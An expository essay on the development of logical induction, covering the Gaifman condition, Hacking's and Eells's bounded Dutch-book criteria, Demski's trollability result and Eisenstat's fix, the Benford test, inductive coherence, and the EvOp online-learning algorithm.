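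For arithmetic, the Gaifman condition is almost too strong. If the reasoner is certain of the axioms, the distribution must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Such a reasoner knows the result of every finite calculation. If a Π1 sentence is true, all its instances therefore have probability 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the sentence itself probability 1. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does the sentence. The same reasoning then covers Π2 sentences, whose instances claim that a number with some property exists, and sentences with any longer pattern of "for every" and "there is".

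A distribution that is certain of every true sentence of arithmetic, including the true Π2 sentences, avoids the unwelcome conclusion of the Sawin–Demski theorem. It is coherent and certain of the true Π1 sentences, so it must violate the theorem's other assumption, that a program can approximate it. A reasoner with a limited computer can't know all of arithmetic, so the distribution gives such a reasoner little guidance.

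### Deciding which one to drop

There are now two impossible combinations of desiderata. The first is 1 (computability), 2 (coherence) and 13 (Gaifman inductivity), and the second is 1, 6, 13 and a weak form of 2. Dropping 2 resolves the first, but it resolves the second only if the reasoner gives up weak coherence as well. Dropping 6 resolves only the second. Computability and Gaifman inductivity are the only desiderata that appear in full in both combinations, so dropping either one resolves both.

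Garrabrant and colleagues dropped desideratum 13 and kept computability, which is much harder to give up because the original question was about a reasoner with limited computing power.

The loss is fairly limited. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to everything provable, so the reasoner still becomes certain, for example, that every whole number is a sum of four squares. The only true Π1 sentences it can remain unsure about are those that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, such as the sentence expressing Peano arithmetic's consistency. A reasoner could check a trillion proofs, find no contradiction, and still give that sentence a probability of 70% forever.

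Adding that sentence as an axiom would make it provable, but Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, so there would be another true Π1 sentence to be unsure of. This uncertainty seems a real loss, since most mathematicians are more than 70% sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the reasoner's predictions about any particular calculation need not be less accurate, as the 5% example suggests.

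### Which bookies a reasoner has to fear

The last obstacle is that in de Finetti's version of the betting argument, only a logically omniscient reasoner is protected from bookies. Neither proof above helps, because dropping Gaifman inductivity does not make a reasoner omniscient. The criterion therefore has to require protection from fewer bookies, which means deciding which ones a reasoner can reasonably lose to.

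Hacking tried to answer this in a 1967 paper, later republished as *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012). It begins with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of probability would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Hacking's solution was to replace logical possibility with what he called *personal possibility*. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. The laws of probability then become:

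- P(A) = 1 if the reasoner knows that A is true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the reasoner knows that A and B are not both true.

In the demanding sense of "know" used here, someone can know A, know that A implies B, and know the rule for inferring B, but still not know B because they have never made the inference. Without this restriction, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would count as knowing every theorem. Hacking revised the betting argument to match, requiring that the bookie know no more than the reasoner about either logic or the world.

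Hacking's standard protects a reasoner who prices "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" at 50 cents each before computing the digit. But Eells pointed out that it also protects far too many others. Suppose a reasoner prices "the digit is 4" at 30 cents and "the digit is even" at 20 cents. If the reasoner hasn't noticed that the first claim implies the second, Hacking's bookie hasn't noticed either, and so cannot knowingly exploit the prices. The standard requires only that people be unaware of their own incoherence, which they can most easily achieve by not thinking.

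The bookie's ability depends on the reasoner's, which is a problem because a lazier reasoner faces a weaker opponent. Eells suggested that the standard should depend on the complexity of the logical facts. Either missing a very complex fact would be excusable and missing a simple one would not, or rationality would come in degrees, according to how complex a fact has to be before the reasoner misses it. He did not try to define a measure of complexity. The 2016 criterion instead limits the bookie's computing time, which is a similar idea in a form that allows proofs.

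### Four ways to weaken a demand

These cases and the items already on the list give four ways to deal with a demand that is too strong. Researchers can drop it, or require it only in the limit, only approximately, or only against limited opponents.

| Demand | Obstacle | Weaker version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence on every day | No program can separate provable from refutable sentences | Coherence in the limit | Any guarantee about a particular day |
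| Coherence on every day | The same | Coherence about "and", "or" and "not" only | Connections that depend on the rest of logic |
| Coherence on every day | The same | Approximate coherence | Exact agreement with the laws of probability |
| Certainty about every true Π1 sentence | Conflict with computability and coherence in the limit | None (dropped) | Certainty about some true sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove |
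| A positive probability for every sentence that is true under some interpretation | Conflict with the Gaifman condition | A positive probability for every sentence with a separating model | An open mind about some of the remaining sentences |
| Safety from every Dutch book | A bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks | Safety from bookies who know no more than the reasoner (Hacking) | Any penalty for failing to think |
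| Safety from every Dutch book | The same | Allowance for missing complex facts but not simple ones (Eells) | A definite standard, until someone defines complexity |

Dropping a desideratum is the simplest option, and it makes sense when others on the list serve most of the same purpose. For instance, non-dogmatism still keeps the reasoner from ruling out a true Π1 sentence.

A requirement about the limit is often easy to state and to meet, but it can be far too weak. For example, a program could search through more proofs each day and assign probability 1 to every sentence it has proved and 0 to every other sentence. In the limit, every theorem gets 1 and every refutable sentence gets 0, as they should. But the program is useless, because it gives 0 to each of the ten possible values of a late digit of π until it has computed the digit, and by then a probability is no longer needed.

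This program does not quite satisfy desideratum 2. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the program assigns probability 0 to both the sentence and its negation forever, but coherence requires the two probabilities to sum to 1. Even so, desideratum 2 does not rule out useless programs, because a reasoner that is coherent in the limit can still output 0 for every sentence during the first trillion days.

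An approximate requirement has a similar weakness unless it includes a deadline. Requiring a reasoner's probabilities for "even" and "not even" to eventually sum to within 1% of 1, with no deadline, is barely stronger than a requirement about the limit. A fixed deadline can bring back the original impossibility, or at least require the reasoner to solve problems that are too hard for the time available. One compromise is to make the deadline depend on how hard a pattern is to notice. Desideratum 3 is vague about when a reasoner ought to have realized that two claims exclude each other, and much of its difficulty lies in making this precise.

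Limiting the opponents can set that standard, since a reasoner then needs to fix only the mistakes that some opponent could find and profit from. But if the opponents are too powerful, only an omniscient reasoner is safe, and if they are as weak as a lazy reasoner, as in Hacking's version, almost any reasoner is safe.

A useful way to check a weakened desideratum is to look for the program that satisfies it with the least computation. If that program plainly reasons badly, the weakened desideratum is no longer worth having, or at least needs to be combined with another.

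### A Bayesian whom true statements can mislead

Sometimes the better response to an impossibility result is to question one of its assumptions. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski considered a reasoner who learns of proofs one at a time and updates on each by Bayes' theorem. Someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push the reasoner's confidence in an undecided sentence as high or as low as they like, while saying only true things.

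The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, that these are coherent about "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem gets probability 0. Let A be a sentence to which the reasoner gives 80%. The manipulator first looks for a theorem B whose probability given A is at most 50%. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 50% given A, and every refutable sentence would have one below 50%. A program could then use these probabilities to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which the argument about γ rules out.

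The manipulator then shows the reasoner a proof of "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is a theorem. Suppose the reasoner had given B a probability of exactly 50% conditional on A. It had then assigned 20% to A being false, 40% to A and B both being true, and 40% to A being true and B false. The new theorem rules out the last case, so the probability of A falls to 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 67%.

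The odds of A have halved, from 4:1 to 2:1. The reasoner's new probabilities meet the same conditions, so the manipulator can find another theorem and halve the odds again. After ten rounds the odds are 1:256, a probability of about 0.4%. Applying the same trick to the negation of A raises the odds, so the manipulator can move them down and up indefinitely.

Each step looks like sensible reasoning. Demski compares it to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom, but they can be misled if they see the surprising consequences of only one side of the question. Demski was less worried about hostile strangers than about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unfortunate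 order.

Demski had hoped that a reasoner might do better by updating on a sentence's provability rather than on the sentence itself. The same post shows that this reasoner can also be manipulated. But both versions assume that the reasoner ignores how it came to see a particular proof. Someone at MIRI compared this to drawing conclusions about the colours in a ball pit without considering how the person showing the balls had picked them.

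*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way around the result. Eisenstat started with a version of Demski's 2012 method that draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and checks them only for propositional consistency. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of accepted sentences as the order in which the world reveals them to the reasoner. If the seventh proof to arrive is of φ, the reasoner updates on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is φ", not only on φ.

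This small change stops the unlimited swings. As long as a sentence S is undecided, the chance of drawing it next is at least μ(S), so its probability can't fall below μ(S). Likewise, the probability of its negation can't fall below μ(not S), so the probability of S can't rise above 1 − μ(not S). If μ gives 1% to S and 0.5% to its negation, the probability of S stays between 1% and 99.5% while S is undecided, whatever order the proofs come in.

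The probabilities also converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. This limit is fully coherent if the reasoner eventually sees every theorem. A program can calculate the probabilities at each stage to any desired accuracy. The original manipulation theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to a reasoner that also takes into account the position of each proof.

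Eisenstat's prior does not work very well in other respects. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, pointed out that the probabilities in μ sum to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have more than 1% each. For all but finitely many sentences, the guaranteed limits are therefore wider than 1% to 99%, and a manipulator may still be able to cause large swings in their probabilities. The prior also continues to assign probabilities as if sentences were drawn at random from μ, even after a long run of proofs that someone has obviously selected. Logical induction cannot be manipulated in this way, though it is not exactly Bayesian, and Demski still regarded it as the best available account of logical uncertainty.

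## Working on two smaller problems first

Demski's 2012 prior, which Eisenstat adapted for his own prior in 2018, was also a starting point for logical induction. Between June 2013 and January 2016, Garrabrant and his collaborators gave up one prior, kept another, and then solved two narrower problems separately, rather than trying to satisfy the whole list of desiderata at once.

### Two ways to extend a set of axioms

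Demski defined his prior by an endless random process:

1. Start with a set of axioms, which may be empty.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. If the sentence is consistent with everything in the set, add it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the set. Every sentence comes up sooner or later. If the process discards φ, the set already implies "not φ", so the process will accept "not φ" when that comes up. In the limit, each run therefore gives a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence. The prior is a weighted mixture of these assignments, so it is coherent.

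No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. But a program can approximate the prior by searching for contradictions within a time limit that increases each day. Any finite series of draws requires only finitely many consistency checks. From some day onward the program gets all of them right, so its probabilities converge.

Garrabrant started in 2013 by asking how to combine different probabilities for the same event. A reasoner faces this problem if it gives one sentence 30% and another 60%, then learns that they are equivalent. His proposal, described in *Worst Case Bayes: Open Problems*, starts every sentence at 1/2 and runs a program that searches for proofs. Whenever the program proves that exactly one sentence on some list is true, the method multiplies the odds of each sentence φ on the list by 2<sup>−x/μ(φ)</sup>, where x is chosen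 to make the new probabilities sum to 1. The fixed weight μ(φ) is larger for shorter sentences, so their odds change by a smaller factor.

A large number, for example, must be divisible by 3, leave remainder 1, or leave remainder 2. Suppose these three claims have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each starts at a probability of 50%. Garrabrant's shift takes them to 39.7%, 30.2% and 30.2%. Demski's process, if it draws each claim or its negation in proportion to the same weights, gives 37.5%, 31.25% and 31.25%. Demski had thought Garrabrant's proposal must be either wrong or equivalent to his own, and small cases like this one showed that they were not equivalent.

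The shifts were meant to lead to a particular assignment, which Garrabrant defined in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. Fix a way the truth could turn out, and score an assignment P by

Σ μ(φ) · log<sub>2</sub>(the probability that P gives to φ's actual truth value),

where the sum covers all sentences. A perfect score is 0, and an assignment that gives 1/2 to everything scores −1 whatever is true. Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment has the best score in the worst case, and that it is coherent. He could not prove that the shifts lead to this assignment, or even that they converge.

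### An axiom that lowered the wrong probability

The proposal failed for a different reason. Given two short, unrelated sentences A and B, Garrabrant's method assigns each a probability of 50%, and assigns 25% to each of the four combinations: both true, only A, only B, and neither.

If "A or B" is then added as an axiom, ordinary conditioning would rule out "neither" and scale up the other probabilities, so "both" would rise from 25% to 33%. In *The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity*, Garrabrant showed that his method instead lowers the probability of "both" to nearly 0.

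The cause is the worst-case score. A and B are short, so they carry far more weight than the longer sentences that describe the combinations. Conditioning would raise each to 2/3. If only one were true, the logarithms for the two sentences would sum to log<sub>2</sub>(2/3) + log<sub>2</sub>(1/3), or about −2.17. Leaving both at 1/2 guarantees −2, which is better, so the method leaves them near 1/2. But if at least one of A and B is true, the probability of "both" must equal P(A) + P(B) − 1, which is then close to 0. When A and B each have 100 times the weight of a combination, "both" falls to about 2%.

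In this case, learning "X implies Y" also sharply lowers the probability of Y, where X is "neither A nor B is true" and Y is "both A and B are true". The implication is false exactly when neither A nor B is true, so it is logically equivalent to "A or B". Conditioning could never lower the probability of Y this way, because Y makes "X implies Y" true. The conditional probability of Y is therefore P(Y)/P(X implies Y), which is at least P(Y).

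Garrabrant's method can do worse because it recalculates everything with the new axiom in place from the start, instead of conditioning on it. Demski's prior does the same, with milder results, as he explained in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*. Suppose his process draws only A, B and their negations, all equally often. With "A or B" as an axiom, it ends with both true only if it first draws A or B (a chance of 1/2) and then draws the other sentence before its negation (another 1/2). So the probability of both stays at 25% rather than falling, though conditioning would raise it to 33%.

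Garrabrant proved that Demski's prior is *monotonic*, his term for a method in which adding consequences of φ as axioms cannot lower the probability of φ. If a run of the process ends with φ in the set of accepted sentences, the set must also contain the consequences of φ, so none of the accepted sentences contradicts them. If those consequences had been axioms from the beginning, the same draws would have led to the same set, so every run that accepts φ would still accept it.

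Garrabrant said he abandoned his proposal because it was not monotonic and Demski's prior showed that monotonicity was possible. Without that prior for comparison, it would have been harder to tell whether the flaw was avoidable, because several of the conflicts among desiderata had turned out to be unavoidable.

Demski also tried to treat learning from proofs as ordinary conditioning. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*, he considered a reasoner that starts with an independent 50% for every sentence and conditions on each implication it proves. This reasoner has an early form of the manipulation problem that Eisenstat later solved. Each theorem of the form "A implies (A or C)", with a new C, halves the odds of A, and each of the form "(A and C) implies A" doubles them. At the time, Demski and Garrabrant left the problem open and turned to other questions.

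### A test with a known answer

In August 2014, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where one topic was how to assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible value of a late digit of π. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant brought a small group in Los Angeles his question about sentences whose truth looks random. The example they aimed to handle was the first digits of enormous numbers.

The example uses numbers that grow very fast. Define 3↑<sup>1</sup>k as 3<sup>k</sup>. For larger n, let 3↑<sup>n</sup>1 be 3 and let 3↑<sup>n</sup>k be 3↑<sup>n−1</sup>(3↑<sup>n</sup>(k−1)). Then 3↑<sup>1</sup>3 is 27, and 3↑<sup>2</sup>3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑<sup>3</sup>3, is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

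All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow *Benford's law*, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d). This is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. For example, six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1. So log<sub>10</sub>(2), or about 0.301, seems the only reasonable probability for "the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1" when n is above 2.

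Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, made this exact. Number all the sentences of set theory φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on, and let s<sub>n</sub> be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1". An algorithm M that takes N and outputs a probability M(N) for φ<sub>N</sub> passes the *Benford test* if

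M(s<sub>n</sub>) → log<sub>10</sub>(2) as n grows.

M must also answer within a time limit that depends on N. The limit can be enormous, but 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 eventually outgrows it, so M cannot simply calculate the digit.

The Benford test has an advantage over the digits of π because an algorithm can't pass it by dividing its confidence equally among the possible digits. That approach gives the Correct 10% for each digit of π, but it gives 1/9, or about 11%, for each possible first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3. To get 30.1% for a first digit of 1, an algorithm has to use the frequencies in examples it can calculate, or some theory that predicts them.

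It could also have the number 0.301 written into its code, so Garrabrant and colleagues needed a general version of the test. They defined an *irreducible pattern with probability p* as an infinite set S of sentence numbers with three properties:

- A fast program can tell which numbers belong to S.
- Every sentence in S has a proof or a disproof.
- No fast program W can pick out part of S in which the frequency of true sentences differs much from p. Among the first m sentences that W picks, the fraction that are true must be within c · k(W) · √(log log m)/√m of p, where k(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole pattern.

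The formula in the last condition comes from a theorem about how far the results of repeated coin flips deviate from their average. The factor √(log log m)/√m is about 1.5% for m = 10,000 and 0.16% for m = 1,000,000. If flipping a biased coin determined which sentences were true, the last condition would hold with probability 1 for some c.

An algorithm passes the *generalized Benford test* if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. Hard-coding the answers can't work, because no list of answers covers every pattern. However, it is only a conjecture that the first digits of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 form an irreducible pattern, so passing the general test guarantees passing the original one only if that conjecture is true.

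### The algorithm that passed

The Los Angeles group spent about six months on the Benford test, and every algorithm they tried failed. In March 2015, Garrabrant found one that worked.

To choose a probability for φ<sub>N</sub>, the algorithm considers the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It rates each candidate P using pairs of short programs, X and Y, that each pick out a class of sentences containing φ<sub>N</sub>. X's class is a proposed answer to the question of which sentences are similar to φ<sub>N</sub>. Y's class is a challenge to that answer. The algorithm looks at the sentences that belong to both classes, takes the first Q of them, all of which it has been able to decide, and calculates the fraction F that are true. Its penalty for P is the larger of two quantities:

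K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)),

where K is a program's length in bits. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X that makes the penalty smallest. It then rates P by the Y that makes this penalty largest, and outputs the P with the best rating.

Suppose φ<sub>N</sub> belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability 0.3. If P is about 0.3, X can be the program that picks out the pattern. No Y can then pick out a part of the pattern with a very different frequency, so the penalty stays below a fixed bound however large N gets. If P is 0.5, let Y be the program that picks out the pattern. For any short X, F will be close to 0.3, and the difference of 0.2 counts for more as more examples are decided. If Y is 20 bits long, the second quantity is about 0.7 after ten thousand decided examples, 6 after a million and 59 after a hundred million. A very long X does not help, because K(X)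 is large. For large enough N, the algorithm must therefore choose a P close to 0.3.

This solves one part of the difficulty with desideratum 4, which was to say which claims count as similar. The algorithm needs no definition of similarity, because it searches all the classes that short programs can describe. But the search is very slow, because the algorithm considers only programs shorter than log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Even at the millionth sentence, it has not reached programs of 20 bits.

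Garrabrant considered the algorithm ugly and improvised. After he had started to write it up, he also noticed a more specific defect. The algorithm gives each numbered sentence a probability only once, so to ask about ψ again with more computing time, one has to ask about "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ", and so on, which are all equivalent to ψ but have larger numbers. If ψ is provable, every sentence in this sequence is true, so the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 and the answers converge to 1. If ψ is refutable, they converge to 0. But if ψ is undecidable, none of these sentences can be proved or disproved, and it is unclear whether the answers converge.

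Demski's prior had the opposite strengths. Its approximations converge to a coherent limit, but this doesn't guarantee useful probabilities for the first digit of 3↑<sup>3</sup>3 before someone calculates it.

Garrabrant and colleagues ended their paper by leaving open whether any algorithm passes the generalized test and also converges on every sentence, and if so, whether the limits can be coherent. Garrabrant adjusted his definitions so that both algorithms fitted the same framework, and from about May 2015 his goal was a single algorithm that did what both of them did.

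### Recognizing a pattern before proving it

He next asked, in July 2015, for more than a coherent limit, hoping to get closer to good behaviour at finite times. This requirement was close to desideratum 3, approximate coherence, but applied to whole sequences of claims. For example, a program might output 0, output 1 or run forever on each input n. A good reasoner should notice, well before it can run the program on a large n, that "the output for n is 0" and "the output for n is 1" can never both be true.

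Garrabrant and colleagues called a sequence of sentences *quickly computable* if some program outputs the nth sentence within a time that is polynomial in n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup> steps. Let M<sub>n</sub>(φ) be an algorithm's probability for φ on day n. The algorithm is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions:

- Its probability for a fixed contradiction, written ⊥, converges to 0.
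- If φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, ... is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) converges.
- If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> is true, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(ψ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) converges to 1.

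The third condition matters most. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on, whose shortest proofs quickly become too long to write down. Exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so the condition requires their probabilities to sum to nearly 1 on late days. The contradictions get probabilities near 0, so M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) must converge to 1. An inductively coherent algorithm therefore becomes confident in the nth theorem by about day n, even if a proof search would take far longer to reach it.

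The same condition covers pairs of equivalent sentences. If φ<sub>n</sub> and ψ<sub>n</sub> are always equivalent, exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, "not φ<sub>n</sub>" and ⊥ is true, and so is exactly one of ψ<sub>n</sub>, "not φ<sub>n</sub>" and ⊥. The sum of the probabilities in each triple therefore converges to 1. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between the probabilities of φ<sub>n</sub> and ψ<sub>n</sub> converges to 0.

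Inductive coherence also implies coherence in the limit. The sequence that repeats the same sentence φ every day is quickly computable, and each sentence in it implies the next, so the probability of φ converges. The other conditions then ensure that these limits satisfy the laws of probability.

This improves on the deadlines from the previous attempts to weaken coherence, because the time allowed now depends on how quickly a program can list the pattern, not on how long the proofs are. The deadline is still generous, because a "day" is only a step in the sequence, and calculating M<sub>n</sub> may take exponential time in n, or longer.

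Garrabrant had defined inductive coherence but had no algorithm that achieved it. In August 2015, a modification of Demski's prior that Demski, Garrabrant and Fallenstein had developed the year before turned out to achieve it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, gives Fallenstein most of the credit for the proof.

The modified process draws random programs instead of random sentences. It feeds a random string of bits to a universal computer (one that can run any program) and reads the output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. If the whole list is consistent with the current set, the process adds all of it. Otherwise it discards the whole list.

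In the original version, the sentences of an infinite pattern have to get into the set one at a time. If each had an independent 50% chance, the first twenty would all get in only about once in a million runs. In the modified version, a single short program can output the entire pattern. If the program is 20 bits long, it also has about a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in the first draw, but that one draw covers every sentence in the pattern. Since the process never stops drawing, the program will come up eventually.

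On day n, the computable approximation draws 2<sup>n</sup> strings and runs each for 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Suppose a 20-bit program lists theorems. The chance that none of the strings begins with this program is about 37% on day 20 and about 0.03% on day 23. A list of theorems cannot contradict a consistent set. It can conflict with an earlier list that contains a contradiction the approximation has not yet found, but only a limited number of earlier lists matter, and on later days the approximation runs long enough to find their contradictions. The probability assigned on day n to the nth theorem therefore converges to 1.

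The third condition concerns a program that lists theorems of the form "exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> is true". On late days the set almost certainly contains the nth theorem, along with each of the three sentences or its negation. It then contains exactly one of the three sentences, so their probabilities sum to nearly 1.

But none of this helps with the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to assign 10% probability to "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is a 7". The conditions concern provable relations between sentences, and "about one in ten of these is true" is not such a relation. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3*, Demski identified a related weakness in the modified prior. A program that lists sentences can leave out any difficult ones it has no answer for, so the process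 has little basis for preferring good predictors to bad ones.

### Forecasters that may abstain

In November 2015, Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, which used an idea from machine learning called *sleeping experts*. The algorithm has a pool of forecasting programs and learns which to follow from their past results. Any forecaster may abstain on any day, so one might predict only first digits of powers of 3 and another only digits of π. Each forecaster thereby sets its own reference class, and the algorithm no longer needs separate programs like X to do so. The algorithm can also evaluate forecasters by comparing them on the claims they do predict.

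In December, Garrabrant devised a harder version of the test, which this algorithm failed. He solved it in January 2016 using a lemma that Taylor had proved for another project. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) presents the resulting algorithm.

In *online learning*, a program makes a series of predictions and learns the outcome of each, usually at once or within a fixed time. A reasoner that predicts the results of large calculations from those of small ones has to wait longer and longer for outcomes, and it makes many more predictions in the meantime.

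Long delays in feedback undermine the usual way of comparing forecasters, which is to add up their errors. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a series of fair coins. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the truth. The best forecaster always gives heads 50%, for an error of 1/4 each time. A "gambler" always gives heads 100%, for an error of 0 or 1.

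Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. After 1,111 predictions, the gambler has a total error of 111 and the best forecaster has 277.75. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler's total rises to 10,111 and the best forecaster's to 2,777.75. The most recent coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions, so the gambler is ahead whenever that coin landed heads. A second gambler who always predicts tails is ahead the rest of the time. An algorithm that follows whoever has the lowest total therefore never settles on the best forecaster.

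Giving later predictions less weight fixes the problem here if the weights make every coin count about equally. But the same weights fail if the forecasters predict the kth coin 10<sup>10<sup>k</sup></sup> times, and choosing new weights for each environment would amount to building the answer into the weights.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), instead compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the previous one's result is known. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin. After 100 coins, the gambler's total error is about 50, and the best forecaster's is exactly 25.

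EvOp numbers all its forecasters and scores each one against the rival that compares most favorably with it. A forecaster far down the list starts with a penalty, and a rival far down the list has to do better to affect the score. EvOp then follows the forecaster with the lowest score. If a forecaster gives the true probabilities, its score stays bounded with probability 1, while the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by more than some fixed amount grows without bound. Only finitely many forecasters can have scores below any given bound, so EvOp eventually chooses among forecasters that agree with the one giving the true probabilities.

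The theorem covers forecasters that abstain. If some forecaster gives the true probabilities on part of the sequence, and EvOp eventually receives the outcomes for that part, EvOp's predictions there converge to those probabilities. EvOp can do this separately for every such part.

EvOp is slow. Comparing the gambler with the best forecaster on 100 coins takes more than 10<sup>99</sup> predictions, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds "weak" was an understatement. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the pool contains only good forecasters and no perfect one. It applies to random events, whereas the outputs of calculations are fixed. To apply the result to calculations, the researchers needed a definition of what makes a fixed sequence random relative to a limited class of programs, and they did not know of a satisfactory one. They had tailored their definition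 of irreducible patterns to the 2015 algorithm. Finally, they had no reason to think that the probabilities EvOp gave a statement and its negation would sum to about 1.

### Why one algorithm should do both

When MIRI announced the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays in April 2016, it reported that each property could be achieved alone but that it was "difficult to get both at once". The methods for one did not seem to help with the other. Inductive coherence came from combining logic with probability, and EvOp, the algorithm for unbounded delays, came from machine learning.

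Simple combinations fail. Suppose EvOp gives 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" and an inductively coherent algorithm gives it 60%. The average is 35%, which is wrong. Using each algorithm only where it does well fails too. Let G be an undecidable sentence, and consider three claims, exactly one of which is true:

| Claim | Inductively coherent algorithm | After replacing one value |
|---|---|---|
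| The nth digit is a 7 | 60% | 10% |
| The nth digit is not a 7, and G is true | 25% | 25% |
| The nth digit is not a 7, and G is false | 15% | 15% |
| Sum | 100% | 50% |

The correction to the digit's probability has to carry over to the other claims. These claims contain G, so frequencies alone cannot determine their probabilities. A successful algorithm would have to learn from frequencies and respect logical relations in the same calculation.

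This difficulty was part of the attraction, because Garrabrant hoped that an algorithm that did both would have to be less ad hoc than his first solution to the Benford test. This was a reasonable hope. An algorithm that has to meet only one requirement can often exploit some peculiarity of it, for example by having 0.301 written into it. The same trick is unlikely to work for a very different requirement, so an algorithm that meets both is more likely to depend on something they have in common.

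The requirements might have turned out to be incompatible, as computability, coherence and Gaifman inductivity had. The 2015 paper had left this question open, and a proof of impossibility would have been useful but not the theory Garrabrant wanted. Because the researchers worked on the parts separately, they had two complete algorithms even if the requirements could not be combined. When MIRI described the combined problem as open, Garrabrant had known for about two months how to solve it.

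## Replacing the list with one criterion

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both of his targets followed from one condition. He imagined gamblers who start with a finite amount of money, see a reasoner's probabilities every day, and can choose when to bet, using the probabilities as prices. One type of gambler can win an unlimited amount of money if the probabilities fail the Benford test, and another type can if they are not coherent in the limit. A reasoner that no such gambler can beat therefore meets both targets.

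### Two gamblers

Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1" at 20 cents, although about 30.1% of them are true. The Benford gambler buys one share, waits until someone has proved or refuted the claim, then buys a share in a later one. After 1,000 settled bets, the gambler has spent $200 and collected about $301. If the price were 50 cents, the gambler would sell shares instead and gain about 20 cents on each.

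The waits are extremely long, but the argument works regardless of their length, provided the gambler never has money in more than one unsettled claim at a time. A gambler who bought a share every day would accumulate unsettled shares faster than proofs arrived, so the possible loss would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues had taken a similar precaution when they made EvOp's comparisons sparse.

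The gambler bets only when the price is low, which would be a mistake if the price tended to be low when the claim was false. The 2015 definition of an irreducible pattern used a formula to handle such selections, but Garrabrant and colleagues later dropped it. They call a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the fraction of true claims converges to p, at any speed, on every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even a rule that looks at the prices. The gambler's policy is such a rule, so about 30.1% of the shares the gambler buys pay out in the long run.

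The coherence gambler has several strategies. If the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, the gambler buys a share at the low price, sells it at the high price, and makes at least 20 cents each time. If the prices instead settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ", although φ and ψ cannot both be true, the gambler sells one share each in φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents, buys a share in "φ or ψ" for 60, and keeps 10 cents. If φ or ψ is true, the gambler receives a dollar for the share it bought and pays a dollar on one it sold. If both are false, none of the shares pays. The gambler can repeat this trade every day.

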